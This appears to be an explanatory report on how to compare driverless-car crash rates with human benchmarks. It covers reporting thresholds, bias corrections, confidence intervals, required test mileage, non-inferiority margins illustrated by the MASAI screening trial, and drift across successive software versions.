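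Waymo's cars had 81 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers and 85 per cent fewer single-vehicle crashes. Crashes with cyclists were the only type for which Waymo's rate was higher, by 19 per cent, but that rate is based on only three crashes.

Teoh and colleagues call their method "unsustainable" because people cannot keep reading every description as fleets grow. They want NHTSA to require mileage by month and place, mark one main record for each crash, and use the same injury and crash codes as in its human databases. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) tried using a language model to read the descriptions. The model classified 27 per cent of a comparable set of incidents as reportable, against 22 per cent for the IIHS researchers. But in tests, irrelevant changes to the text altered its answer about 18 per cent of the time.

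### What counts as a crash

American drivers generally have to report a crash to the police only if someone is hurt or the damage exceeds a threshold. During the study, the threshold was $1,000 in California and Texas and $300 in Arizona.

Companies with driverless cars have had to report far more. California has required them to report any damage during testing since 2014. NHTSA's Standing General Order extended similar reporting nationwide in 2021 and covered any physical contact with the car. One report describes a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. An amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025 raised the damage threshold closer to the one for police reports, so a drop in reported incidents after that date doesn't show that the cars became safer.

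Ignoring these rules makes a driverless fleet look much worse than it is. The 736 incidents include 372 with a driverless Waymo car. The same fleet gets three very different results, depending on which of them a researcher counts:

| Waymo incidents counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with the human rate of 4.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All incidents | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| "Yes" and "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
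| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

The middle row is a cautious choice. Even among the incidents the researchers marked "yes", the companies' reports mention police involvement in only 68 per cent.

Researchers can also include human drivers' minor crashes instead of excluding the fleet's. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) discusses a benchmark for human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco of one crash every 15,414 miles, or 65 per million miles. This is 27 times the police-reported rate in the IIHS study. Most of the difference probably comes from minor contacts that drivers would never report.

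A third option is to count only crashes in which an airbag inflated, since both police and companies record this. This leaves far fewer crashes to analyse, but deciding which ones to count takes little judgement.

Towing is a less objective measure, because operators tow automated cars with little damage if they can no longer drive themselves. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated car needed a tow, and 159 in which the other vehicle did. If damage explained the difference, the automated cars should need fewer tows, because they are usually standing still when another vehicle hits them. When Jang counted any tow as a sign of a serious crash, reversing crashes made up ten times as large a share for driverless cars as for human drivers. Counting only tows of the other vehicle left no reversing crashes.

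### Crashes that people don't report

About half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes in the United States go unreported, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Police data therefore understate the human crash rate. Driverless-car companies report almost every crash because they risk penalties if they don't, so a direct comparison makes their fleets look worse.

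Waymo corrects for this by raising the human rate for injury crashes, on the assumption that 32 per cent of them go unreported:

corrected rate = reported rate ÷ (1 − 0.32)

The correction increases the human rate by 47 per cent. In Waymo's data up to December 2025, its cars had 0.71 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent below the corrected human rate of 3.90. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.65 and the reduction 73 per cent. Waymo applies no correction to its airbag comparison, which still shows a reduction of 83 per cent, so the overall result does not depend on the correction.

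Teoh and colleagues leave the human rate unchanged and remove from the fleet's record the crashes that people would not report. A researcher should not fully apply both this correction and an increase in the human rate to the same crashes, because that would correct for the same bias twice and favour the fleet.

A national correction may also be wrong for a particular city. In its September 2025 release notes, Waymo (2025) explained that California police data systematically miss crashes that cause only property damage. It stopped showing police-reported crashes on its website, though the figures are still available to download.

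This gap may explain much of the weak result for San Francisco in the IIHS study. The human rate for all crashes there is about half of Phoenix's, but the rates for injury crashes are almost the same, at 1.27 and 1.33 per million miles. Arizona's lower damage threshold probably also widens the difference in the all-crash rates. For injury crashes, Waymo's rate is about 75 per cent lower than the human rate in San Francisco and 81 per cent lower in Phoenix. These percentages are rough because Waymo had only five such crashes in San Francisco and seven in Phoenix.

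### Road type and speed

People crash less often per mile on motorways, which have no junctions or pedestrians. Including motorways lowers the human crash rate and makes a fleet that stays on city streets look worse. Waymo's driverless cars did not use motorways during the IIHS study, so the researchers removed motorway crashes and miles from the human data. Waymo does the same in its own comparisons. The correction is substantial because 22 per cent of the police-reported human crashes happened on motorways.

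The bias reverses when the automated vehicles do more of the motorway driving. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* examines a manufacturer's claim that its more automated cars crashed 43 per cent less often than its less automated ones. The difference fell to 10 per cent after the researchers adjusted for motorway driving.

Speed is harder to correct for, because the researchers in the IIHS study had no mileage figures by speed limit. In that study, 48 per cent of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with about 8 per cent of human crashes. Crashes at lower speeds hurt fewer people, which probably favours Waymo in the injury comparison. Driving more on slow city streets could raise or lower the number of crashes, because these streets also have many junctions and parked cars.

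### Place and time

Crash rates also vary within a city and are generally higher in dense districts. Taxis go where their passengers are, so a benchmark for a whole urban area can make a taxi fleet look too dangerous. Waymo corrects for this with a method from Chen and colleagues that weights the human rate by where the fleet drives:

benchmark = sum over all districts of (fleet's share of miles × human crash rate)

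Suppose people have 8 crashes per million miles in the centre of a city and 2 in the suburbs. They drive 20 per cent of their miles in the centre, so their average is 3.2. A taxi fleet that drives 70 per cent of its miles in the centre should be compared with 6.2, the rate people would have with the same mix of miles. If the fleet has 4 crashes per million miles, its rate is 25 per cent higher than people's actual average but 35 per cent lower than the adjusted one.

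For San Francisco, the IIHS researchers used the whole urban area, including Oakland, although Waymo drove mostly within the city. The table compares Waymo's rate of 0.77 injury crashes per million miles in the San Francisco area up to December 2025 with four possible benchmarks.

| Human benchmark | Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's rate in comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Whole urban area, counting crashes instead of vehicles | 0.71 | 9% higher |
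| Whole urban area, counting vehicles | 1.27 | 39% lower |
| The same, corrected for unreported crashes | 1.87 | 59% lower |
| Waymo's benchmark, corrected and weighted by district | 7.47 | 90% lower |

The first benchmark contains the unit error, assuming the national average of 1.8 vehicles per crash. The second compares every alleged injury in a Waymo crash with only police-reported injuries. The third includes too many quiet suburbs. Waymo's benchmark fits its driving best, but is also four times the third one. Most of that difference probably comes from location, although the two calculations also cover different years and vehicle types. Waymo publishes its mileage by small area, so outsiders can check the weighting.

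Waymo has not corrected its crash comparisons for time of day. Late-night driving is riskier, and 41 per cent of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened in the dark, compared with 27 per cent of human crashes. If its cars do more of their driving at night than people do, a benchmark averaged over the whole day is too strict for them. The human mileage figures are yearly averages, so researchers cannot easily split them by hour.

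Weather is less of a problem because none of these cities gets much snow. Snow therefore distorts neither side's crash rate, but the results can't show how the cars would perform in a snowy city.

### Vehicle type

All of Waymo's driverless cars are passenger vehicles, while the human data in the IIHS study also include lorries and motorcycles. The researchers made no adjustment because passenger vehicles account for more than 90 per cent of urban miles. Any effect is probably small, but it may favour Waymo in the injury comparison because motorcyclists are easily hurt. Waymo's own benchmark includes only passenger vehicles.

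Robotaxis are newer than most cars on the road, and new cars have better brakes and safety equipment. Comparing robotaxis with all cars therefore credits the driving software with some of the safety benefit of that equipment.

To account for newer equipment, Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), in a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, compared Waymo with people driving recent models. They used liability claims, which other people make against a vehicle's insurer for damage or injury, and adjusted the human rate by postcode. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than drivers in general. Compared with drivers of recent models, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent, so newer equipment explains little of the difference.

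Insurance claims avoid the problem of police reporting, but they have their own biases. Some people never file one, and a company may settle a doubtful claim to avoid publicity. Outsiders also cannot recalculate the result from public records, although they can do so for Waymo's crash comparisons.

### Passengers

Unlike human-driven cars, robotaxis often drive empty. In the IIHS study, 31 of Waymo's 64 driverless crashes happened with nobody on board. Of these, 81 per cent caused only property damage, compared with 55 per cent of the crashes with passengers. Empty cars therefore lower the fleet's injury rate even if they drive no better than human drivers.

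Jang estimated how much empty cars lower the injury rate in driverless-car crashes. Across several companies, someone was hurt in 28 per cent of these crashes, compared with 66 per cent of crashes of human-driven cars. When the driverless car had passengers, the figure was 44 per cent, so empty cars explain about 42 per cent of the gap. The correction is imperfect, because trips with passengers may follow different routes at different times.

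Nobody can calculate a full injury rate for occupied robotaxis, because Waymo does not publish how many miles it drives with passengers. Airbag crashes are a useful substitute, since they depend much less on how many people are in the car.

Teoh and colleagues note that exposing fewer people to injury may also be a real benefit to the public, provided robotaxis don't add too much traffic.

### Fault

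The IIHS researchers and Waymo count every crash, whoever caused it. This is fair as long as they do it for both self-driving cars and human drivers, because the human rate also includes drivers whom someone else hit.

Comparing only the crashes the fleet mainly caused with all human crashes overstates the fleet's safety. The IIHS researchers judged that Waymo's car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of the 64 crashes. That is 0.20 per million miles, 95 per cent below the human rate of 4.06. A fairer comparison would also exclude human drivers who were not mainly to blame. If each human crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average and one driver who is mainly to blame, the human rate falls to about 2.3 and the reduction is 91 per cent.

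Fault is also hard to judge from the operators' own reports. In Jang's data, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes. The language model, which read only the operators' descriptions, identified 7 of them. The same wording could also mislead human readers, though perhaps less easily.

Counting all crashes also has the advantage of including those that an automated car provokes, for instance by braking abruptly. In Waymo's data up to December 2025, injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions were 96 per cent below the human benchmark, but rear-end crashes were only 44 per cent below it. In most of these rear-end crashes, the other driver probably ran into the Waymo car. The IIHS study found 13 two-vehicle crashes in which another driver hit a Waymo car from behind and two in which a Waymo car hit another vehicle from behind.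 Even so, other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind 40 per cent less often per mile than they hit human-driven cars, though with so few crashes the difference may be due to chance.

### Waymo's studies and the RAVE checklist

Waymo employees wrote the company's main crash studies, and the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* published them after peer review. The first covered 7.1 million miles. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into 11 types. *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported that Waymo puts the reduction in injury crashes in that study at 79 per cent.

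Waymo now uses the same methods to update the figures on its website. The latest update, with data up to June 2026, shows 82 per cent fewer injury crashes and 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. Peer reviewers have examined the methods but not necessarily each update. The figures combine all the software versions Waymo has used, so they cannot show whether the newest version is better or worse than the previous one.

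The IIHS and Waymo results for injury crashes are close in percentage terms but not in absolute numbers. Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS found 0.28 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 1.49 for human drivers, a reduction of 81 per cent. Waymo's own figures up to December 2025 were 0.71 and 3.90, a reduction of 82 per cent. Waymo counts every alleged injury in its own crashes and raises the human rate to account for unreported injuries. The IIHS researchers left minor complaints out of Waymo's count and did not adjust the human rate for unreported injuries. Only Waymo weights the human rate by district, so the close match in percentages is partly luck.

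Mixing the two sets of figures gives very different answers. Waymo's figure for its own cars, 0.71, is 52 per cent below the IIHS figure for human drivers, 1.49. The IIHS figure for Waymo's cars, 0.28, is 93 per cent below Waymo's figure for human drivers, 3.90.

The two comparisons are also not fully independent. Both use crash reports that Waymo filed and mileage that it published, so an error in the reports or the mileage would affect both comparisons.

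Researchers from both organisations also helped write a common guide, the Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation (RAVE) checklist. *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) contains 15 recommendations. The contributors' employers included Waymo, Cruise, IIHS, Swiss Re and several universities, so companies with fleets to assess helped write the guidance for assessing them.

The checklist first recommends making the crash and mileage data comparable between the automated fleet and its baseline. Where a bias remains, researchers should show how much it could change the result, or choose the assumption that makes the automated fleet look less safe. They should also describe the fleet, publish their steps in enough detail for others to repeat them, and not assume that a fleet with few minor crashes will have few serious ones.

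Another recommendation is to report crashes per mile instead of miles per crash, because equal gains in miles per crash can mean different reductions in the crash rate. Going from 250,000 to 500,000 miles per crash halves the rate, while going from 750,000 to 1 million reduces it by a quarter.

### The claim of 9.1 against 4.1

A common claim is that self-driving cars have 9.1 crashes per million miles and human drivers have 4.1. The numbers appear to come from a 2015 University of Michigan study by Brandon Schoettle and Michael Sivak. They counted 11 crashes in about 1.2 million miles of testing by Google, Delphi and Audi, which gives 9.1. For human drivers, they started with about 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles and raised the rate to 4.1 to account for unreported crashes.

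The comparison was weak even then. With only 11 crashes to analyze, Schoettle and Sivak could not rule out that the self-driving cars were safer. They also found that none of those cars had been at fault. The human figure seems to count crashes rather than crashed vehicles. Multiplying it by 1.8 to convert it to crashed vehicles gives 7.4, which removes most of the gap.

The study describes present fleets even less well, because its cars were early prototypes with a person at the wheel ready to take over, and Google's project has since become Waymo, with new vehicles and software. The IIHS study covers about 40 times as many miles, all without a driver. Its human rate of 4.06 happens to be close to 4.1, but it counts vehicles in police-reported crashes on city streets in four areas and is not adjusted for unreported crashes.

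Other old test data give high crash rates for the same reasons. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) lists 63 crashes in 4.1 million miles of Waymo's testing from 2015 to 2019, or 15 per million miles. Companies had to report even trivial contacts during those tests.

### Fleets without published mileage

Apart from Waymo, the companies in the IIHS study, including Cruise and Zoox, published little or no mileage data, and no national rule requires them to publish it. California's regulators collect some mileage data, which allowed Chen and Shladover to estimate crash rates for Cruise in San Francisco, but their figures for Cruise's driverless service covered less than a million miles.

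Without mileage data, nobody outside these companies can tell whether their cars crash more or less often than human drivers. Zoox had 10 reportable crashes and Waymo had 89, but Zoox could have the higher rate if it drove far fewer miles. Waymo's results also can't be generalized to the rest of the industry. Teoh and colleagues limit their conclusions to the driverless cars they studied because another company's software may perform quite differently.

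Jang partly avoided the need for mileage data by comparing the types of crash instead of their frequency. The share of crashes that involved a single vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on how Jang defined a reportable crash. The share in which one car turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large. But Waymo accounted for 79 per cent of the driverless incidents in the comparison. The comparison also can't show whether driverless cars crash less often, because a company's mix of crashes would be the same if its cars crashed ten times as often in every category.

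## How much evidence is enough, and how much worse is allowed

In the IIHS study, Waymo's driverless cars had 68 per cent fewer reportable crashes per mile than human drivers. That figure is based on 64 crashes, and the same cars would probably have had a slightly different number over another 50 million miles. An authority has to decide how much of a difference could be luck, and whether to accept a system that is a little worse than its reference.

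Statisticians usually compare two rates as a ratio:

rate ratio = rate of harm with the new system ÷ rate of harm with the reference

A ratio of 0.8 means 20 per cent less harm. Because data are limited, analysts report a 95 per cent confidence interval around the estimate. If they repeated the study many times, about 95 per cent of such intervals would contain the true ratio.

### Better, not much worse, and no difference found

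"At least as safe" can mean several things in a statistical test. A company shows that its system is safer if the whole confidence interval for the ratio of new to old harm rates lies below 1. Alternatively, the authority can set a non-inferiority margin, the largest amount by which the new system may be worse and still pass. With a margin of 20 per cent, the upper end of the interval must be below 1.2. Finding "no significant difference" means only that the interval includes 1, which can happen because there is too little data.

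Suppose human drivers have exactly 2 crashes per million miles and the margin is 20 per cent. The four fleets below are invented.

| Fleet | Crashes | Miles | Rate ratio (95% interval) | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 100 million | 0.75 (0.63–0.88) | Better |
| B | 200 | 100 million | 1.00 (0.87–1.15) | Not worse by more than 20% |
| C | 1,100 | 500 million | 1.10 (1.04–1.17) | Worse, but by less than 20% |
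| D | 2 | 1 million | 1.00 (0.12–3.61) | Too little data |

Fleets B and D have the same observed crash rate, but only B passes. D's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from far below the human rate to more than three times it. Its owner could still truthfully say that the fleet showed no significant difference from human drivers. Fleet C passes even though the data show that it is more dangerous than human drivers. An authority that sets a margin accepts this possibility in advance.

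Waymo's Austin result in the IIHS study is a real case like D. It rests on two crashes, and its interval runs from about an eighth of the human rate to almost four times it.

The choice of test also affects what a company gains from collecting data. If an authority approves every system that nobody has shown to be worse, a company does best by driving as little as possible. If the company has to show that the upper end of the interval is below the margin, a small dataset makes approval harder to get. Safety approval should use the second test, because under the first a lack of data would count as evidence of safety.

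### When no one has died yet

Deaths are so rare that a new fleet may not have had any. If they occur independently and at a constant rate, the probability of driving n miles without one is e^(−rate × n). This falls to 5 per cent when the rate multiplied by n is about 3. After n miles without a death, therefore,

95% upper limit on the death rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

According to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), Americans died on the roads at a rate of 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles that year. A fleet would have to drive

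3 ÷ (1.10 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 273 million miles

without a death to show that its rate was no higher.

The required mileage varies slightly with the source of the fatality rate. Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* gives NHTSA's rate for the first half of 2026 as 1.02, which raises the requirement to 294 million miles. The National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* gives a rate of 1.12 for the same period, which lowers it to 268 million. NHTSA counts deaths within 30 days of a crash, while the Council counts them for up to a year.

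If there is a single death, the upper limit rises to about 4.7 ÷ n, so the fleet needs 431 million miles to show a rate no higher than 1.10. With two deaths it needs 572 million. The company also has to fix the mileage or the testing schedule in advance. If it could repeat the test every few million miles and stop as soon as it passed, it would have many chances to pass by luck.

### How many miles it takes

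Kalra and Paddock (2016) made the best-known calculation of this kind in *Driving to safety*, a RAND Corporation report. They used American rates from 2013 to work out how far self-driving cars would have to travel to support various claims with 95 per cent confidence.

| Claim | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human one, if no events occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
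| The fleet's own rate is known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is lower than the human one, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row comes from the formula

miles = r × ((1.645 + 0.842) ÷ (h − r))²

where h is the human rate and r is the fleet's true rate. The number 1.645 corresponds to 95 per cent confidence, and 0.842 gives a fleet that really is better an 80 per cent chance of passing. Without the 0.842, the requirement for deaths falls to 5 billion miles, but the better fleet then has only an even chance of passing. Failing a fleet that is actually safer is also a serious error, because it can delay a technology that would save lives.

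The formula for the required mileage divides by the square of the difference between the two rates, so smaller improvements take far more miles to prove. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet with a death rate only 5 per cent below the human one would need to drive 215 billion miles.

They point out that an authority could reduce the mileage required by allowing a non-inferiority margin. With a margin of 10 per cent, the fleet has to show that its death rate is below 1.1 times the human rate. If its true rate is 20 per cent below the human one, the same formula gives a requirement of 5 billion miles, less than half as many as before but still far beyond any test programme.

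The number of miles needed also depends on the confidence required. Kalra and Paddock mention that the car industry sometimes uses 50 per cent confidence for components. At that level, 64 million miles without a death would be enough, while 99 per cent confidence would take 422 million. An authority cannot use a statistical formula to decide how much risk of approving a dangerous system it should accept.

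Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Real fleets now cover miles faster. Waymo's driverless total rose from about 50 million miles at the end of 2024 to more than 270 million by June 2026. At that pace, a fleet would cover the 161 million miles needed for injuries in just over a year, but the 11 billion needed for deaths would take about 75 years.

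Their main conclusion, that test-driving alone cannot show before release that these cars are safe, therefore still holds for deaths. It is weaker for injuries, although Waymo drove most of its miles after opening its service to the public.

### What 64 crashes show

Counts of rare, independent events vary from one period to another by roughly the square root of the count. The square root of 64 is 8, and a 95 per cent interval extends about two of these units on either side, giving roughly 48 to 80 crashes. An exact calculation gives 49.3 to 81.7. Divided by 50 million miles, the range is

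0.99 to 1.63 crashes per million miles

or 24 to 40 per cent of the human rate of 4.06. Luck alone is therefore a very unlikely explanation for Waymo's lower rate. The calculation treats the human rate as fixed, which is reasonable because it comes from more than 900,000 vehicles in crashes, and its own sampling error is only about 0.2 per cent.

The interval accounts for chance but not for mistakes in deciding which incidents to count. If the researchers had counted only the incidents they confidently judged reportable, Waymo's rate would have been 0.50, well below the bottom of the interval. Their judgement about doubtful incidents therefore affects the result more than chance does.

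The study provides much less evidence about deaths. Teoh and colleagues found no reports of fatal crashes involving highly automated vehicles between July 2021 and December 2024. With no deaths in 50 million miles, the upper limit on the death rate is 6 per 100 million miles, more than five times the national rate. A fleet as dangerous as the average American driver would average 0.55 deaths over that distance and have a 58 per cent chance of having none. The national rate is only a rough comparison, because it includes driving on motorways and country roads that Waymo's cars did not use.

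Counting crashes instead of deaths is one way to deal with the shortage of data. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a mailing-list discussion of the RAND calculation, argued that crashes might be the more important measure. Seat belts and airbags stop many crashes from becoming fatal, and driverless cars will still have them. On his reading of the RAND graph, a million miles, or 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each, would be enough to test the crash rate.

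This works if the fleet's crashes are about as deadly as human ones. Dividing the national death rate by the human crash rate in the IIHS study gives, very roughly, one death for every 370 crashed vehicles. Waymo's cars crash less often, so their death rate would match the human one if one in 116 of their crashes killed someone. Applying the zero-event rule to 64 crashes without a death rules out only a share above about one in 21, so one in 116 remains possible. Crashes at the low speeds typical of Waymo's driving are unlikely to be that deadly, but this is a judgement based on how cars crash, not a result from the 64 crashes.

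### Using what engineers already know

The mileages above don't account for what engineers knew about a car before it went on the road. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion from December 2025, calls this unrealistic, because anyone developing such a vehicle would take many precautions that support some confidence in its safety. The contributor considers it more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to that confidence.

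Bayesian statistics can answer this. An analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution that represents beliefs about the failure rate before testing, and updates it with the test results. But few engineers can justify a complete distribution. When the test produces no deaths, the conclusion depends heavily on details of the prior that the analyst may have chosen for mathematical convenience.

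Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use conservative Bayesian inference, which needs only a partial prior. The developer states a design goal for the death rate, ε, and the probability θ that the car already meets it. Many prior distributions fit those two values, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

If nobody has died in n miles, the least favourable distribution puts probability θ exactly on the design goal and the rest just above p, the rate the company wants to rule out. To become 95 per cent confident that the true rate is no higher than p, the company then needs

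miles = ln(19 × (1 − θ) ÷ θ) ÷ (p − ε)

The 19 is 95 divided by 5. Zhao and colleagues set p at the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and ε at a hundredth of that rate.

| Prior confidence that the car meets the goal | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

The 476 million and 69 million figures are theirs, and the other two follow from the formula. With a prior confidence of 50 per cent, the required mileage is almost the same as Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. A company that starts with 95 per cent confidence doesn't need to drive at all, because it has already assumed the confidence that the driving was meant to establish.

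A prior of 90 per cent is a very strong claim here, since it means being 90 per cent sure, before any road test, that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers. Zhao and colleagues suggest that support could come from simulations, the record of similar systems, and checks on a simple safety monitor, built without machine learning, that can stop the car. An assessor would have to decide whether such evidence justifies 90 per cent.

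The method also treats every mile as independent and equally risky, which Zhao and colleagues accept as an approximation. Because the developer has claimed nothing about rates below the design goal, no amount of driving without a death can show that the car is better than that goal. After a single death, the method requires 3.9 billion miles to support a rate of about 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles, even with the 90 per cent prior. A standard Bayesian analysis that starts by treating all rates as equally likely requires 1.15 billion.

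The main advantage of conservative Bayesian inference is that it expresses the prior belief as a number that an assessor can challenge. A mailing-list contributor who had worked on the problem concedes that strong claims are still hard to prove, and that confidence in a system after safe driving depends heavily on confidence in it beforehand.

### Choosing a margin: the MASAI trial

Medical researchers often test whether a new treatment is not much worse than the old one, because the new one may have other advantages, such as lower cost or fewer side effects. They have to choose the margin, which is how much worse the new treatment is allowed to be, before they see the results, since afterwards they could pick one just wide enough for the treatment to pass.

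The margin must be small enough that the new treatment keeps a worthwhile part of the old one's benefit. Otherwise, the new treatment could pass while being no better than doing nothing. Within that limit, doctors and patients have to judge how much extra harm the new treatment's other advantages could justify.

MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, shows how this works for a learned component. In the standard method, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI-supported method, software estimated the risk from each examination, assigned it to one or two radiologists, and helped them detect suspicious areas. The AI therefore replaced most of the second readings.

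*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main result. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. They later excluded 19, leaving 53,043 women with AI and 52,872 without (The ASCO Post, *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*). Random assignment makes the groups comparable, so the trial avoided most of the matching problems that affect crash statistics.

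The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. This is a stricter test than counting the cancers found at screening, because some of those might never have caused harm. The margin was 20 per cent, so the AI group could pass even if its rate was plausibly up to 1.2 times the control group's.

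| Result | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers that screening detected (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end was below the limit of 1.2, so the AI-supported method passed. The confidence interval includes 1, so the trial did not show that the method reduces interval cancers. It did find a statistically significant improvement in sensitivity. Earlier analyses found that AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent and increased the number of cancers detected by 29 per cent, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

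The trial only narrowly showed non-inferiority. The two groups had about 175 interval cancers in total, so few that the upper end of the confidence interval was about 35 per cent above the estimate. To pass, the AI group needed an observed rate at least 11 per cent lower than the control group's, and its rate was 12 per cent lower. If the two methods had been equally good, the trial would have had only about a one-in-five chance of passing. The trial would have failed on the same data if the margin had been 10 per cent.

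The margin allowed about 35 extra interval cancers for every 100,000 women screened. Doctors, patients and health authorities would have to decide whether a large saving in radiologists' time could justify that risk. A country where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram would need its own comparison, because the AI would replace a different screening process there.

A percentage that seems modest in one field can be very large in another. An estimated 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025. If self-driving cars took over all that driving and had a death rate 20 per cent higher, about 7,300 more people would die each year.

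### How small allowances add up

Suppose an authority lets each new generation of a system be up to 10 per cent worse than the one before it. If every generation uses the whole allowance, the fifth has

1.1⁵ = 1.61

times the original risk, although each one passed its test. With the 20 per cent margin from MASAI, two generations could raise the risk by 44 per cent. Medical statisticians call this gradual decline "biocreep". GAMAB, the French rule that a new transport system must be at least as good as a comparable existing one, does not allow a margin on paper, but limited evidence can still let a slightly worse system through. If that system then becomes the reference, the same decline can begin.

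The remedy is to compare each generation with both the original reference and the previous generation. A limit of 10 per cent above the original risk then applies to the fifth generation as it did to the first.

American rules for medical devices allow chains of comparisons. Many devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a similar device already legally on the market. The new device must have the same intended use. If its technology differs, the differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions, and the evidence must show that it is as safe and effective as the predicate. The predicate may have reached the market by comparison with an older device, and that one by comparison with another.

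Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023) traced these chains in *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices and their 510(k) predicate networks*. More than a third of the AI devices they studied, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared from 2019 to 2021, had direct predicates without AI. The AI's task also changed often along the chains, especially in radiology. They found only a few recalls that might have involved the AI.

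These findings do not show that the devices became less safe. But the low number of recalls is only weak reassurance, because a hospital may not notice when software misses slightly more cases than its predecessor. The changes of task are the greater concern, because no single error rate covers both a device that measures a tumour and a successor that selects which patients a doctor should see first. If both devices did the same job, a 10 per cent decline could at least be measured.

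### Agreeing changes in advance

Software makers want to update their products more often than a regulator can review them. Since 2022, American law has allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their risks and benefits. It can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

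The law also allows other manufacturers to use only the originally authorised version as a predicate, not one since changed under the plan. Any decline caused by those changes therefore cannot pass directly into another manufacturer's comparison.

How far a single product can drift depends on the plan's acceptance test. Suppose a detector finds 90 per cent of tumours, and the plan allows each update to lose up to two percentage points from the previous version. Five updates could reduce detection to 80 per cent. If the loss is measured from the original version instead, detection cannot fall below 88 per cent, barring errors in the testing.

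Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021) simulated such policies in *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device*. Biocreep occurred regularly under simple policies that did not limit the overall rate of wrong approvals. Policies that did limit it controlled bad updates without blocking many good ones. The simulations assumed that the patient population and data source stayed the same, but in a hospital either can change.

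### Evidence from an older version

A software update raises a similar problem for cars, because the old version drove all the miles so far. Those miles are still useful evidence, but counting them in full would assume that the update made nothing worse.

Zhao and colleagues extended their method to the case where a new version replaces an old one. The old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for 95 per cent confidence under the strong prior. Engineers believe the new version is no worse, and how many miles it must drive depends on how sure they are.

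| Confidence that the new version is no worse | New miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

With a 1 per cent doubt that the new version is as safe as the old one, it needs 19 million miles of driving. With a 20 per cent doubt, it needs more than the 69 million miles that a brand-new car with the strong prior would need. Zhao and colleagues explain that the old version had strong evidence behind its design goal, whereas the only claim about the new version is that it is probably no worse. In the least favourable case, there is a 20 per cent chance that the old version was excellent and the update made it less safe. Only driving the new version can rule that out, because the old version's safe miles give no evidence about the update's effect.

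A developer with good evidence about the new version itself should include it rather than rely only on a comparison with the predecessor. That evidence might come from repeating the original tests or checking that the safety monitor still works.

Moving an unchanged car to new conditions has much the same effect. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives an invented example of a car that has driven through a winter and will continue in summer. Difficult situations make up 14 per cent of winter driving and 9 per cent of summer driving, and the assessor is 90 per cent confident that the car is no more likely to fail in summer. A thousand winter scenarios without a failure then replace only about 120 summer ones.

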